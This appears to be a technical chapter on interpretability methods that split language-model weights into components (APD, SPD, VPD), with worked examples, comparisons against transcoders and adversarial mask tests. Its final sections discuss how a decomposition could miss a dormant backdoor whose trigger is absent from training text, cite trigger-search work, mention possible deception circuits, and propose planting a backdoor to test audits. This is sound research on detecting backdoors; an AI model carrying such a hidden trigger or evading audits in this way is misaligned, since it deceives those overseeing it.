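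These results concern the hardest cases, and a particular trained network may be much easier. The SVHN network of Dooms and colleagues was nearly quadratic despite its three layers. Nor do they exclude valid bounds that are larger than the true maximum. The simplest such bound follows from the layer-by-layer calculation. If $T$ is the tensor for one output of an $L$-layer network, then for every input

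$$|y(x)| \le \|T\|_F\,\|x\|^{2^L}$$

where $x$ includes the appended 1 if there is one. The same inequality turns the truncation theorem of Dooms and colleagues into a bound on the change in each output, although they leave bounds on the loss to future work.

The bound loosens quickly with depth. Suppose the first layer computes $\|x\|^2$ from 512 inputs and each later layer squares the result, so the true maximum over inputs of length 1 is 1 at any depth. The bound is then about 23 for one layer, 512 for two and 262,144 for three.

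## Splitting an ordinary network's weights into components

The algebra for bilinear networks doesn't apply to most existing language models, because they have other nonlinear functions between their weight matrices. Parameter decomposition splits only the weights and leaves those functions unchanged. Researchers first tried it on toy models in January 2025, and in a paper dated April 2026 they used it on a small language model.

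### What the parts should be like

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) sets three requirements for the parts. They must add up to the network's weights, the network should need as few of them as possible on any one input, and each should be simple, which in practice means made of low-rank matrices in few layers.

Each requirement rules out a useless answer that the other two would allow. Without the requirement that parts be simple, the complete set of weights could count as a single part. It would add up correctly, and every input would need only that one part, but it would explain nothing. Without the requirement that each input need few parts, every individual weight could be its own part. These parts would be very simple, but a typical input would need most of them. Without the requirement on the sum, one could invent simple parts that imitate the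 network's outputs but have nothing to do with its weights.

A few parts can be enough only if many of the network's weights have no effect on its output for a given input. For example, when a ReLU neuron outputs zero, the weights that multiply its output have no effect. A rank-one matrix $uv^\top$ also outputs zero whenever its input is perpendicular to $v$. Braun and colleagues give the example of a network that has stored the fact that the sky is blue. Removing the weights that store this fact should change the network's predictions about the sky but not its other predictions, even if those weights are spread across several layers.

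Singular value decomposition, the standard way to split a matrix, generally doesn't find such parts. It writes the matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices with perpendicular input directions and perpendicular output directions, so it can't give more parts than the matrix's rank. A matrix that maps five features into two dimensions has rank 2, so the decomposition gives two parts instead of the desired five.

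Singular value decomposition also doesn't account for how later layers use a matrix's output. Suppose a matrix multiplies its first input by 1 and its second by 10, and the next layer doesn't use the second output. Ranked by singular value, the second component is ten times as important as the first, even though removing it wouldn't change the network's output.

### A toy model with known parts

A small model from earlier work on superposition provides a test with a known answer. It compresses five input features into two numbers and then tries to recover all five:

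$$\hat x = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

$W$ has two rows and five columns, one for each feature. Few features are active at a time, and training typically arranges the columns as a regular pentagon, with 72 degrees between neighbouring columns.

If only feature 3 is active, $Wx$ is a multiple of column 3. When $W^\top$ reads the features back out, the overlap between directions produces false readings for some of the other features, but the bias and the ReLU mostly remove them. Replacing $W$ with a matrix that keeps column 3 and has zeros elsewhere therefore gives nearly the same output. There are five such matrices, one per feature. The researchers treat them as the correct decomposition because they add up to $W$, each has rank one, and an input requires only those for its active features.

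In a perfect pentagon, the two singular values of $W$ are equal, so the singular value decomposition isn't unique. Any two perpendicular directions in the plane can serve as singular vectors.

### From full weight vectors to rank-one parts

The first method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), makes every part a full set of weights for the network. In each training step, it runs the network and uses gradients to estimate how much each part contributes to the output. It then runs the network with only the $k$ parts with the highest estimates and adjusts them to reproduce the original output. Two further penalties push the parts to add up to the original weights and to have low rank.

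APD found the five columns, but it had problems that ruled out larger models. Each part takes as much memory as the whole network. The researcher also has to choose $k$, the number of parts in use, and a poor choice gives a wrong decomposition. Nobody knows the right $k$ in advance for a real network. Finally, gradients are unreliable for estimating the effect of removing a part. They measure the effect of a tiny change, and when attention is focused almost entirely on one position, a tiny change does almost nothing, even if removing the part would redirect the attention.

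*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaced all of this with a method called SPD. It splits each weight matrix into rank-one matrices, called subcomponents, whose number can exceed the rank of the matrix. Each subcomponent can be stored as a pair of vectors, which saves a lot of memory. The 38,912 subcomponents of the language model described below take up about 121 million numbers in this form, compared with about 1.1 trillion as full sets of weights.

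SPD also doesn't use $k$ or gradient estimates. For each subcomponent, a small auxiliary network predicts a causal importance, a number from 0 to 1 for how much the subcomponent is needed on the current input. The method then multiplies the subcomponent by a random number, its mask, between that importance and 1. A subcomponent with importance 1 stays fully on, while one with importance 0 may be fully on, partly on or off. Training penalizes differences between the masked network's output and the original's. On its own, this penalty would lead the auxiliary network to predict 1 for every subcomponent, so another penalty pushes the importances towards 0.

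Both papers compared the recovered parts with the true columns in the five-feature model and in a larger one with 40 features in 10 dimensions. A cosine similarity of 1 means that the directions match, and a length ratio of 1 means that the sizes match:

| Method and model | Cosine similarity | Length ratio |
|---|---|---|
| APD, 5 features in 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 0.893 |
| APD, 40 features in 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 0.935 |
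| SPD, 5 features in 2 dimensions | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| SPD, 40 features in 10 dimensions | 1.000 | 1.010 |

APD found components that pointed in the right directions but were 7 to 11% too short. In the smaller model, it worked only with a special adjustment. SPD corrected the lengths and needed less tuning.

Bushnaq and colleagues then inserted an identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged, into the middle of the model. A transcoder can describe such a layer with more and more features, each for a narrower set of inputs, becoming sparser each time. This problem is called feature splitting. SPD found the five columns and exactly two subcomponents for the 2×2 identity matrix, the fewest that can add up to it. APD failed on this model.

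The results are harder to judge when nobody knows the right answer. In another toy model, 50 neurons compute 100 simple functions, one for each input. APD split the matrix that reads the neurons' outputs into about 100 parts, one for each function. SPD found 50 subcomponents that are always used together, so they effectively form one large part. Bushnaq and colleagues thought beforehand that either answer was possible. They prefer SPD's answer and attribute APD's to a poorly chosen $k$. But SPD also split the matrix into about 100 parts when they set its importance penalty too high. Later work on SPD's successor traced most of this splitting to an implementation detail that let masks become slightly negative.

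### Masks chosen to do damage

SPD worked on toy models, but attempts to apply it to language models showed that random masking rarely produces the most harmful combination. Suppose the auxiliary network marks 100 subcomponents as unimportant, half of which raise some output by 0.01 while the other half lower it by 0.01. Random masks typically change the output by about 0.03, because most of the effects cancel, but removing only the 50 that raise the output lowers it by 0.5.

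*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) reports that after training with random masks alone, an optimiser could find masks for supposedly unimportant subcomponents that made the output worse than random. The paper's method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), therefore also trains on masks optimised to damage the output as much as possible.

VPD writes each weight matrix as

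$$W = \sum_c U_c V_c^\top + \Delta$$

Each subcomponent reads how far the incoming activation points along $V_c$ and writes a multiple of $U_c$. The remainder $\Delta$ is whatever the subcomponents leave over. An auxiliary network called the causal importance function then predicts an importance $g_c$ for every subcomponent at every position in the text. The mask for a subcomponent is

$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\,r_c$$

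where $r_c$ can be any number from 0 to 1. If $g_c = 0.3$, for example, the mask lies between 0.3 and 1. The remainder always has importance 0, so the network should work with any fraction of it. For a masked run, the method replaces $W$ with $\sum_c m_c U_c V_c^\top + m_\Delta\Delta$ at each position, using the masks for that position.

The masks vary independently because removing several subcomponents at once can hide what each one does. If one subcomponent adds 3 to an output and another subtracts 3, removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing only one changes it by 3. VPD therefore has to give both a high importance. A method that only tested removing all the subcomponents labeled unimportant together could miss both.

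Training minimises a weighted sum of five losses:

| Loss | What it penalises | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic reconstruction | Changes in the output under random masks | Unneeded parts can be removed in ordinary combinations |
| Adversarial reconstruction | Changes in the output under masks chosen to do damage | Unneeded parts can be removed in bad combinations too |
| Importance minimality | High importances | Each input needs few parts |
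| Frequency minimality | Subcomponents that are important on many inputs | Each part does only one job |
| Remainder penalty | Large entries in $\Delta$ | The subcomponents account for nearly all of the weights |

Both reconstruction losses use the KL divergence to compare the original and masked models' predictions for the next token. The KL divergence is zero when two probability distributions agree and grows as they differ. For each batch of text, the adversarial loss starts its search from the previous batch's values of $r_c$ and improves them in three steps. This takes less compute than starting afresh, but it doesn't guarantee finding the worst masks.

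The importance minimality loss adds up $g_c^{\,p}$ over all subcomponents. The exponent $p$ starts at 2, which makes training easier, and falls to 0.4. An importance of 0.1 adds 0.01 to the loss at the start and about 0.40 at the end. By then, the penalty is closer to a count of the subcomponents in use, so using many slightly important subcomponents no longer lowers the penalty.

The frequency minimality loss discourages single subcomponents from doing two unrelated jobs, which they can do even when they are rank-one matrices. The researchers noticed that some subcomponents did one job when the activation pointed strongly along $V_c$ and another when it pointed the opposite way. Importance minimality doesn't favor separating the two jobs. If each job comes up at 1,000 positions in a batch and never at the same one, the total is 2,000 uses whether one subcomponent does both jobs or two subcomponents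 do one each. The frequency loss multiplies each subcomponent's number of uses by the base-2 logarithm of one plus that number. This gives about 21,900 for the combined subcomponent and about 19,900 in total for the separate ones, so splitting them lowers the loss.

Bushnaq and colleagues derived the logarithm from an argument about how precisely one has to specify a frequently used part, but they say they chose it largely by trial and error, and they don't claim it is the best measure of simplicity.

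### One training step by hand

A 2×2 matrix with two subcomponents shows how the losses interact. The numbers here are made up for illustration, and squared error replaces the KL divergence to keep the arithmetic simple. Halfway through training, suppose that

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 0 & 1.1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad U_1V_1^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad U_2V_2^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

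with $U_1 = (1,0)$, $V_1 = (2,0)$, $U_2 = (1,1)$ and $V_2 = (0,1)$. The remainder $\Delta$ has 0.1 in the bottom right corner and zeros elsewhere.

On the input $x = (1, 0.2)$, the original output is $(2.2, 0.22)$. The first subcomponent contributes $(2, 0)$, the second $(0.2, 0.2)$ and the remainder $(0, 0.02)$. The importance function predicts 1 for the first subcomponent and 0 for the second.

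For the stochastic loss, the method draws a mask of, say, 0.6 for the second subcomponent and 0.5 for the remainder. The masked output is $(2.12, 0.13)$, and the squared error is $0.08^2 + 0.09^2 = 0.0145$. For the adversarial loss, the optimiser sets both masks to 0 because that maximises the error. The output is then $(2, 0)$, and the squared error is 0.0884, about six times as large.

Raising $g_2$, the importance of the second subcomponent, forces the mask up and reduces both errors. With a weight of 0.5 on each reconstruction loss, as in the published setup, the two losses together fall at a rate of about 0.098 per unit of $g_2$. The importance minimality loss with $p = 1$ instead rises by a fixed amount per unit of $g_2$, equal to the coefficient the researcher has chosen. Training therefore raises $g_2$ if that coefficient is 0.05, but leaves it at 0 if the coefficient is 0.2, in which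 case the method treats the second subcomponent as unneeded on this input. The frequency loss has no effect at $g_2 = 0$ because its slope there is zero.

The remainder penalty is the average of the squared entries of $\Delta$, here 0.0025. It pushes the bottom entry of $U_2$ above 1, so the second subcomponent supplies the missing 0.1. The method adjusts the vectors $U_c$ and $V_c$ and the importance function together in this way, over many batches of text.

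A subcomponent is "unneeded" on an input if removing it increases the error by less than a chosen penalty, so it may still have some effect. The weights alone guarantee that the first subcomponent outputs exactly zero on every input whose first entry is zero. But the claim that an input doesn't need the second subcomponent still relies on a predictor trained on data.

### A decomposed language model

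Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, which they had trained on part of The Pile. They decomposed all 24 weight matrices in its attention and MLP layers, about 28 million weights in total. They did not decompose the remaining parameters, which convert tokens to vectors and back.

The decomposition started with 38,912 subcomponents, but training left most of them unused. Only 9,972 were alive at the end, meaning that their average importance was above one millionth. At any one position in the text, an average of 205 have an importance above zero, which is about 2% of those alive. That averages fewer than nine per matrix, while most of the matrices could have a rank of up to 768. Both counts vary widely between layers. The first layer has 3,709 live subcomponents and the second has 848, while the last layer accounts for 92 of the 205.

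An eight-layer transformer predicts the importances from the activations entering all 24 matrices. Based on its published dimensions, it has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the language model being explained. It reads the text in both directions, so a subcomponent's importance at one position can depend on later words.

To find out how much of the model's behaviour the subcomponents capture, the researchers measured its cross-entropy loss on new text, where lower is better. They left out the remainder $\Delta$ and tried several kinds of mask. They also translated each loss into pretraining compute recovered, which is the share of the original training run after which the model had reached the same loss:

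| What stays on | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only importances above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only importances above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Each subcomponent scaled by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only importances above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The drop in performance looks much larger when measured by training compute than by loss. With only the subcomponents whose importance is above 0, the loss rises by 0.23, so the model assigns about 20% less probability to the correct token on average (as a geometric mean). But the original model had already reached this loss after 12% of its training. Small improvements in loss take a lot of compute late in training, so even a rise from 2.71 to 2.72 counts as losing 18% of the training compute.

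Removing all the subcomponents with importance 0 also does more harm than applying random masks, which leave many of them partly on. If these subcomponents had no effect, the two results would be the same. The 205 subcomponents in use at a typical position are a good approximation of what the model does there, but the thousands of others together still have some effect. Masks chosen by an optimiser can do far more damage than any in the table.

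Training on those exact masks would easily improve the lower rows. Bushnaq and colleagues chose not to, because the subcomponents could then reproduce the right outputs without reflecting how the model computes them. They compare their results with an earlier study in which replacing a single layer of GPT-4 with a sparse autoencoder recovered 10% of the pretraining compute. Their own figures are for a whole model, but a far smaller one, so the comparison is weak evidence of how VPD would do on a model like GPT-4.

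A subcomponent can respond strongly to an input without being important, because later layers may suppress its effect. The researchers therefore track both its importance and its activation, which measures how far the input points along $V_c$. To judge whether subcomponents have recognisable meanings, they showed a language model several texts on which a subcomponent is important and one on which it isn't, and asked the model to pick the odd one out. When they ignored importances below 0.1, the subcomponents scored about as well as the features of transcoders trained in the usual way.

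#### Grouping subcomponents

A single mechanism may need several subcomponents, in the same matrix or in different ones. Bushnaq and colleagues group them into components by looking for the grouping with the shortest description. Each time a component is in use, its cost is

$$\log_2 k + \alpha\,r$$

where $k$ is the number of components and $r$ is the total rank of the matrices in the component. The logarithm is the number of bits needed to say which component is in use. Merging subcomponents that usually occur together saves on this term, but raises the second one whenever the input needs only part of the merged component.

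The researcher chooses $\alpha$. With about 10,000 components and $\alpha = 10$, merging two equally common subcomponents is worthwhile if each is in use more than about 60% of the time that the other is. Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune $\alpha$ carefully, and they rarely used the groups in their analysis because most subcomponents made sense on their own.

### How it compares with transcoders

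Bushnaq and colleagues also trained transcoders on the same model and replaced all four MLP layers with them at once. Some transcoders imitated one layer each, while others, called cross-layer transcoders, could write to several. VPD increased the loss less than either kind for the same number of active parts. This held for three ways of counting the parts. One of them counts every active parameter, which accounts for a VPD subcomponent having more parameters than a feature of a single-layer transcoder.

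But the comparison favoured VPD, because the researchers had trained it to match the model's final output. They had trained the transcoders in the usual way, to match the output of each layer. When they trained new transcoders to match the final output, VPD's lead disappeared. The results for single-layer transcoders also depended heavily on whether the test matched the training:

| Method | Added loss when tested as trained | Added loss when tested differently |
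|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on the original model's activations | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Transcoders trained on activations containing earlier transcoders' errors | 0.32 at best | 1.6 to 2.2 |
| Transcoders trained one layer at a time | 0.13 to 0.19 | 0.56 to 0.99 |
| VPD, keeping importances above 0 | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

Each transcoder in the first row learned from the original model's activations, while each one in the second row learned from activations that already contained the errors of the transcoders before it. A transcoder that imitated its layer correctly would do about equally well on both kinds of activations. The transcoders in the second row had learned to compensate for each other's errors, and they failed when those errors were absent.

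A transcoder is better for reproducing the model's output in a fixed setup, but VPD is better when the conditions may change, which is closer to what a claim about untested inputs requires. However, these tests changed only what the replacement layers received from earlier layers and did not use unusual texts.

VPD also avoided feature splitting. When the researchers varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the usual number, 6,500 to 7,000 were alive each time, whereas the number of live features in the transcoders grew almost in proportion to the number available. (The count of live subcomponents here differs slightly from the one above.) If VPD split one subcomponent into many narrow ones and marked only one of them as important on each input, the masks could turn several of the others back on. The output would then be too large and point in the wrong direction,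 so the reconstruction losses discourage such splitting.

VPD did less well in a test of whether repeated runs find the same parts. The researchers ran each method with different random seeds and matched every part to the most similar one in another run. For VPD, the average cosine similarity was 0.48 for the write directions and 0.52 for the read directions, compared with about 0.13 before training. Transcoders trained in the usual way scored 0.81, and cross-layer transcoders scored 0.61. When trained on the final output, they scored 0.44 and 0.35 respectively.

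Two runs of VPD on the same network can find quite different subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally good decompositions. In that case, a statement such as "the model uses 205 parts here" depends on the particular decomposition as well as the network.

### Editing one subcomponent

If a subcomponent does one job, changing it should affect that job and little else. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this on emoticons. They found six subcomponents in the third layer's MLP that are important on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but rarely on the same character elsewhere. They changed one of the six to try to make the model complete these emoticons as a surprised face, ":o".

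The edit needed no training. It kept the subcomponent's read direction $V_c$, so the subcomponent still responded to the same inputs, and replaced its write direction $U_c$ with the direction that raises the score of the token "o". The sign had to be reversed because this subcomponent's inputs point against $V_c$ when it is in use. A larger scaling factor strengthens the edit, which makes "o" more likely but also has more side effects.

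To measure side effects, the researchers compared the predictions of the edited and original models on the 20 tokens before and after each emoticon, and on all other text where the subcomponent isn't important. They also compared the edit with LoRA, a standard method that trains a small low-rank addition to a weight matrix. They trained these additions to make the model predict "o" after the start of an emoticon while keeping its predictions on the surrounding tokens the same.

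With 947 training examples, LoRA gave a better trade-off than the manual edit on both kinds of text. With only 10 examples, it was still better on text near the emoticons, which it had trained on, but worse on text in general. The researchers suspect that some of the edit's side effects arise because one more layer processes its output before the model makes a prediction.

They call the experiment preliminary and say they deliberately chose a task for which the model seemed to have a few dedicated subcomponents. The test counts success only at positions where the edited subcomponent is important, so it doesn't show what happens to emoticons that depend mainly on the other five. It does show that someone can use a subcomponent to make a targeted change without training examples. But because of the side effects, one can't assume the rest of the model's behaviour stays the same after such an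 edit.

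## Testing whether a weight decomposition holds beyond its training data

Parameter decomposition starts from a network's weights, but much of its output depends on sampled text. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Braun and colleagues used VPD to split a language model's weights into subcomponents and a remainder, which add up to the original weights for every input. Which subcomponents VPD finds, and which it marks as needed on a given input, depend on its training text. In the published tests, the learned subcomponents and markings do fairly well under ordinary conditions but fail badly when an optimiser searches long enough for a weak point.

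### What each part of a decomposition rests on

Because the parts sum exactly to the original weights, the decomposed network with every part switched on gives the same output as the original on every token sequence, including an undiscovered backdoor trigger. But this would be true of any set of subcomponents, even random ones.

Braun and colleagues selected the useful subcomponents by training on about 13.1 billion tokens from The Pile, a quarter of the number they had used to train the language model. This took 400,000 steps on batches of 64 texts, each 512 tokens long. They trained the causal importance function on the same text. Naming the subcomponents used much less text. For each one, a language model read up to 30 examples of text on which the subcomponent was important and wrote a label of about eight words.

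| Statement | What supports it | Inputs it covers |
|---|---|---|
| The subcomponents and the remainder add up to the weights | The definition of the remainder | All |
| A subcomponent outputs zero when its input is perpendicular to its read direction | The subcomponent's two vectors | All |
| The network's computation consists of these subcomponents | Training on 13.1 billion tokens | Text similar to the training text |
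| This input needs only these subcomponents | A predictor trained on the same tokens | Text similar to the training text |
| This subcomponent deals with emoticons | A label based on up to 30 examples | Text similar to the examples |

This dependence on data is hard to avoid. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, note that a matrix has many possible decompositions, and that the weights alone don't determine which parts the model uses on its data. Their own method relies on data even more, because it trains rank-one parts to reproduce a matrix's output on recorded activations and doesn't require the parts to add up to the matrix. One could still define a remainder afterwards, but training wouldn't keep it small.

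### A decomposition that fits every training input

Braun and colleagues describe a decomposition that would reproduce a network's output on every training input but explain nothing. It has one part for each training input, made up to give the right output on that input and marked as needed only there. One more part, never marked as needed, makes the parts sum to the original weights. The result is a lookup table that can be built without looking inside the network and gives no information about new inputs.

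A network with two weights is enough to show this. Suppose it computes $y = x_1 + x_2$, so its weights are $(1, 1)$, and the training inputs are $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 1)$. The correct output is 3 for both. A lookup table could use these parts:

| Part | Weights | Marked as needed on |
|---|---|---|
| A | $(3, 0)$ | $(1, 2)$ |
| B | $(0, 3)$ | $(2, 1)$ |
| C | $(-2, -2)$ | Neither |

The parts add up to $(1, 1)$, and one part is enough to reproduce the network's output on each training input. Part A alone gives 3 on $(1, 2)$, and part B alone gives 3 on $(2, 1)$. But A wrongly suggests that the network triples its first input and ignores its second. On the new input $(1, 1)$, the network outputs 2, while A and B each give 3.

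To exclude such tables, VPD requires that the output stay nearly the same when someone removes the unneeded parts in any combination, wholly or partly. On $(1, 2)$, let $m_B$ and $m_C$ be the fractions of B and C that remain switched on. The output is then

$$3 + 6m_B - 6m_C$$

Removing B and C together leaves the output at 3, so the table would pass a test that removes all unneeded parts at once. But removing only C raises the output to 9, and removing only B lowers it to −3.

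The published decomposition has 38,912 subcomponents for billions of positions, too few for a complete lookup table, but a partial one could still arise, similar to the feature splitting seen in transcoders. The requirement also affects which parts appear in an explanation. In their LessWrong post about the work, Braun and colleagues report that adversarial removal seemed important for identifying the parts that mattered in their graphs of single predictions. They think this casts doubt on many other methods for finding subnetworks, which remove parts at random or look for the largest set they can remove at once.

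### Combining explanations of single inputs

An explanation of one prediction is of limited use unless it can be combined with others. Suppose input $x_1$ needs the set of parts $S_1$, and input $x_2$ needs the set $S_2$. One would like the network made from both sets to work on both inputs:

$$f(x_1 \mid S_1 \cup S_2) \approx f(x_1) \quad\text{and}\quad f(x_2 \mid S_1 \cup S_2) \approx f(x_2)$$

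Here $f(x \mid S)$ is the network's output when only the parts in $S$ are switched on. The requirement about combinations implies both statements. On $x_1$, the parts that belong only to $S_2$ are unneeded, so keeping them on while switching off the other unneeded parts is a permitted combination. The same argument applies to $x_2$. The lookup table fails this test because A and B together have weights $(3, 3)$ and give 9 on both training inputs.

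The argument works for any number of inputs. Braun and colleagues hope to use it to combine explanations of single predictions into an explanation of a narrow behaviour, such as closing brackets, and then into explanations of broader behaviours. They say it is still unclear whether their decomposition is robust enough for this.

Even a perfectly robust decomposition would guarantee the result only for the inputs that went into the combined set. A new case of bracket closing might need a part that none of the earlier cases needed. A researcher can add cases until new ones stop contributing parts, but this provides only evidence from a sample. The test also relies on the importance function to detect when a new case needs another part.

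### What happens under stronger attacks

Nobody can test every combination of masks. Bushnaq and colleagues, who designed the earlier method with random masks, reasoned that random sampling checks every combination "with some probability", but that probability can be extremely small. If the harmful combination requires 50 particular masks below 0.1 and 50 others above 0.9, a random draw produces it with probability $10^{-100}$.

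Braun and colleagues therefore also used an optimiser to search for harmful masks. On 128 evaluation texts of 512 tokens each, they measured the KL divergence of the masked model's predictions from the original model's. The last column, calculated from this divergence, gives the average ratio of the masked model's probability for a token to the original model's. The average is a geometric mean weighted by the original model's predictions.

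| Optimisation steps | KL divergence | Probability relative to the original |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 | 44% |
| 40 | 1.35 | 26% |
| 80 | 3.84 | 2% |
| 160 | 25.3 | About $10^{-11}$ |
| 320 | 40.2 | About $3 \times 10^{-18}$ |

After 20 steps, the masked model still wrote text that made some sense. After 160 steps, its predictions were worse than giving all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability. Equal probabilities would give a divergence of at most 10.8, so a divergence of 25 means the masked model is confidently wrong.

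The figures from training make the decomposition look much better. At the end of training, the divergence was 0.24 under random masks and 0.57 under the adversary used for training, which took only a few steps per batch. Both figures were also measured with only a random subset of the weight matrices masked at a time.

The divergence was still rising between 160 and 320 steps, and a longer or better search could find masks that do more damage. Because the optimiser may not have found the worst masks, 40.2 is a lower limit on the maximum damage. The table gives no upper limit.

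### Noise in the unused parts

Braun and colleagues would like more robustness than this but argue that complete robustness may be the wrong goal. In theoretical models of superposition, a network contains more circuits than neurons and uses only a few at a time. The unused circuits still add small errors, which mostly cancel. An adversary can break the cancellation by removing only the circuits whose errors share the same sign. The output then changes a lot, even though the network was not using any of those circuits.

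At a typical position in the published decomposition, about 9,800 of the live subcomponents are unneeded. Even if each changed some output by only 0.001, with half raising it and half lowering it, removing the roughly 4,900 that lower it would raise the output by about 4.9.

Braun and colleagues evaluate the decomposition with an adversary that must use the same settings on all the texts in a batch, so that it searches for systematic flaws rather than errors specific to individual texts. Settings that exploit such errors on one text should do little on another. The researchers also suggest judging robustness by how people will use the decomposition. For example, someone who wants to erase a model's knowledge of biology would remove the subcomponents that matter in biology texts. That choice is unlikely to match the errors on an unrelated text, and if it did, the edited model would misbehave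 on only a few inputs.

This is a reasonable standard for editing, but it doesn't fully explain the results in the table. The adversary there already had to use the same settings for 128 texts, and it still destroyed the model's predictions. Either the decomposition has systematic flaws, or an optimiser choosing tens of thousands of settings can fit the errors on 128 texts at once. Applying the same settings to new texts would help distinguish these explanations. If the damage carries over, the flaws are systematic. Part of the failure may also come from testing subcomponents one by one, which is stricter than testing groups that always switch on and off together.

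Someone who needs a guarantee can't ignore the errors in either case. Braun and colleagues say that the unused circuits are slightly involved in the computation, and that a description without them is only mostly faithful. They accept this because the errors matter only in exponentially rare cases. But an attacker looks for rare cases, and may be able to make the errors add up by choosing the input instead of the masks. Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that superposition may be a major cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs with tiny changes that fool a network. In their toy models, changing the amount of superposition changed the network's robustness, and training for robustness changed the amount of superposition. If they are right, a proof about the network has to bound the total effect of the unused parts.

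### Searching over masks and searching over inputs

The attacks in the table changed the masks and kept the texts fixed. For sampled texts $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the optimiser looked for

$$\max_r\; \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n D\big(f(x_i),\, f(x_i \mid r)\big)$$

where $r$ stands for the adversary's settings and $D$ for the divergence. A claim that the explanation holds for every input in a set $X$ concerns a different maximum:

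$$\max_{x \in X}\; D\big(f(x),\, f(x \mid S(x))\big)$$

where $S(x)$ is the set of parts marked as needed on $x$.

A decomposition can pass the mask test perfectly and still fail on a new input. For example, if every sampled input to the earlier network $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + 100\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 10)$ lies between 0 and 10, removing all or part of the second neuron's outgoing weight doesn't change the output, so even an unlimited search over masks would find no error. But at $x = 11$ the network outputs 111 with that weight and 11 without it.

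Failing the mask test also doesn't prove that the explanation is wrong on some input. A deployed model runs with all of its weights, and a user can choose the text but can't switch off subcomponents. The harmful masks in the table are therefore not themselves a way to attack the model.

For very short texts, it is possible to search every input. The model's vocabulary allows about 2.5 billion two-token texts. Running the model and the importance function on all of them would process about 5 billion tokens, less than half the number used to train the decomposition. This would find the true worst case among two-token texts, though such texts are of little practical interest. With three tokens, there are already about $1.3 \times 10^{14}$ texts.

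For longer texts, a search can cover only some of the possible inputs. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), which looks for backdoor triggers, calls a search over the entire vocabulary computationally infeasible for many modern language models. Its method gets the model to reproduce memorised poisoned training examples, then searches the extracted text for phrases that behave like a trigger. A similar search could look for texts on which the needed parts alone give a different prediction from the full model. Each such text would disprove the explanation for that input, but failing to find one would not prove the explanation correct.

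No one appears to have published an experiment of this kind on a parameter decomposition. Braun and colleagues measured loss on new text of the same kind as the training text, which tests whether the decomposition works on similar samples.

### A mechanism that no training input triggers

A dormant mechanism is one that has no effect on any input used to train the decomposition. A backdoor may be dormant if the auditor's text doesn't contain its trigger. Its weights are still included in the sum of the parts, but training doesn't require them to form a separate part. This argument is based on how the losses work, and experiments have yet to confirm it.

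Consider a layer with three inputs and two outputs:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 10 \end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose the third input is zero in all the training data, so the weight of 10 is dormant. A helpful decomposition would have one part for each nonzero weight. Another decomposition merges the whole second row into a single part, which is also a rank-one matrix:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 10 \end{pmatrix}$$

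On every training input, the two decompositions give the same outputs under all corresponding masks. Each input needs the same number of parts in both, since a separate part for the dormant weight would never be needed. The remainder is also zero in both, so none of VPD's losses favours one over the other. The losses only discourage leaving the 10 in the remainder.

On the trigger $(0, 0, 1)$, the layer outputs $(0, 10)$. The importance function was trained on data in which the merged part matters only when the second input is nonzero, so it may mark the part as unneeded here. The explanation would then predict $(0, 0)$. If an analyst had labeled the part "passes on the second input", that label would also be wrong, even though it fits every recorded example.

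The 10 is easy to see in such a small matrix, but in a real model, a dormant mechanism could be spread over many subcomponents. Before the main training, VPD spends 400 steps fitting the subcomponents to the weights without using any text, which probably gives many of them a small share of the dormant weights. If no text ever activates the dormant direction, the losses that depend on text can't combine those shares later. But the triggers of real backdoors consist of ordinary tokens, so ordinary text may partly activate the weights involved, and training might then separate some of the mechanism.

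A mechanism that is rare in the training data has a better chance of being given a part in the decomposition than one that is absent. Including it lowers the divergence and adds to the importance penalty only at the positions where it acts, so rarity by itself doesn't remove the incentive to give it a part. With the published settings, marking an otherwise unused subcomponent as fully important at one position lowers the total loss if ignoring it would raise the divergence there by more than about 0.0003. A commenter on the LessWrong post guessed that circuits related to deception might be active on about one token in 10,000 in pretraining text. At that rate, such a circuit would have been active about 1.3 million times while Braun and colleagues trained their decomposition.

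Braun and colleagues count a subcomponent as dead if its average importance is below one in a million, which can exclude parts that matter only rarely. A subcomponent that is fully important at one position in ten million would matter about 1,300 times during training, yet they would count it as dead. An auditor looking for backdoors should therefore inspect some of the subcomponents below the threshold, even though most of them probably do nothing.

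Researchers could test whether a decomposition holds beyond its training data by planting a backdoor in a model and decomposing the model twice, once using text that contains the trigger and once using text that doesn't. For each decomposition, they would check whether the parts marked as needed on triggered text reproduce the backdoor, and whether removing a few of those parts disables it. The decomposition trained with the trigger would show whether the method can isolate the backdoor at all.

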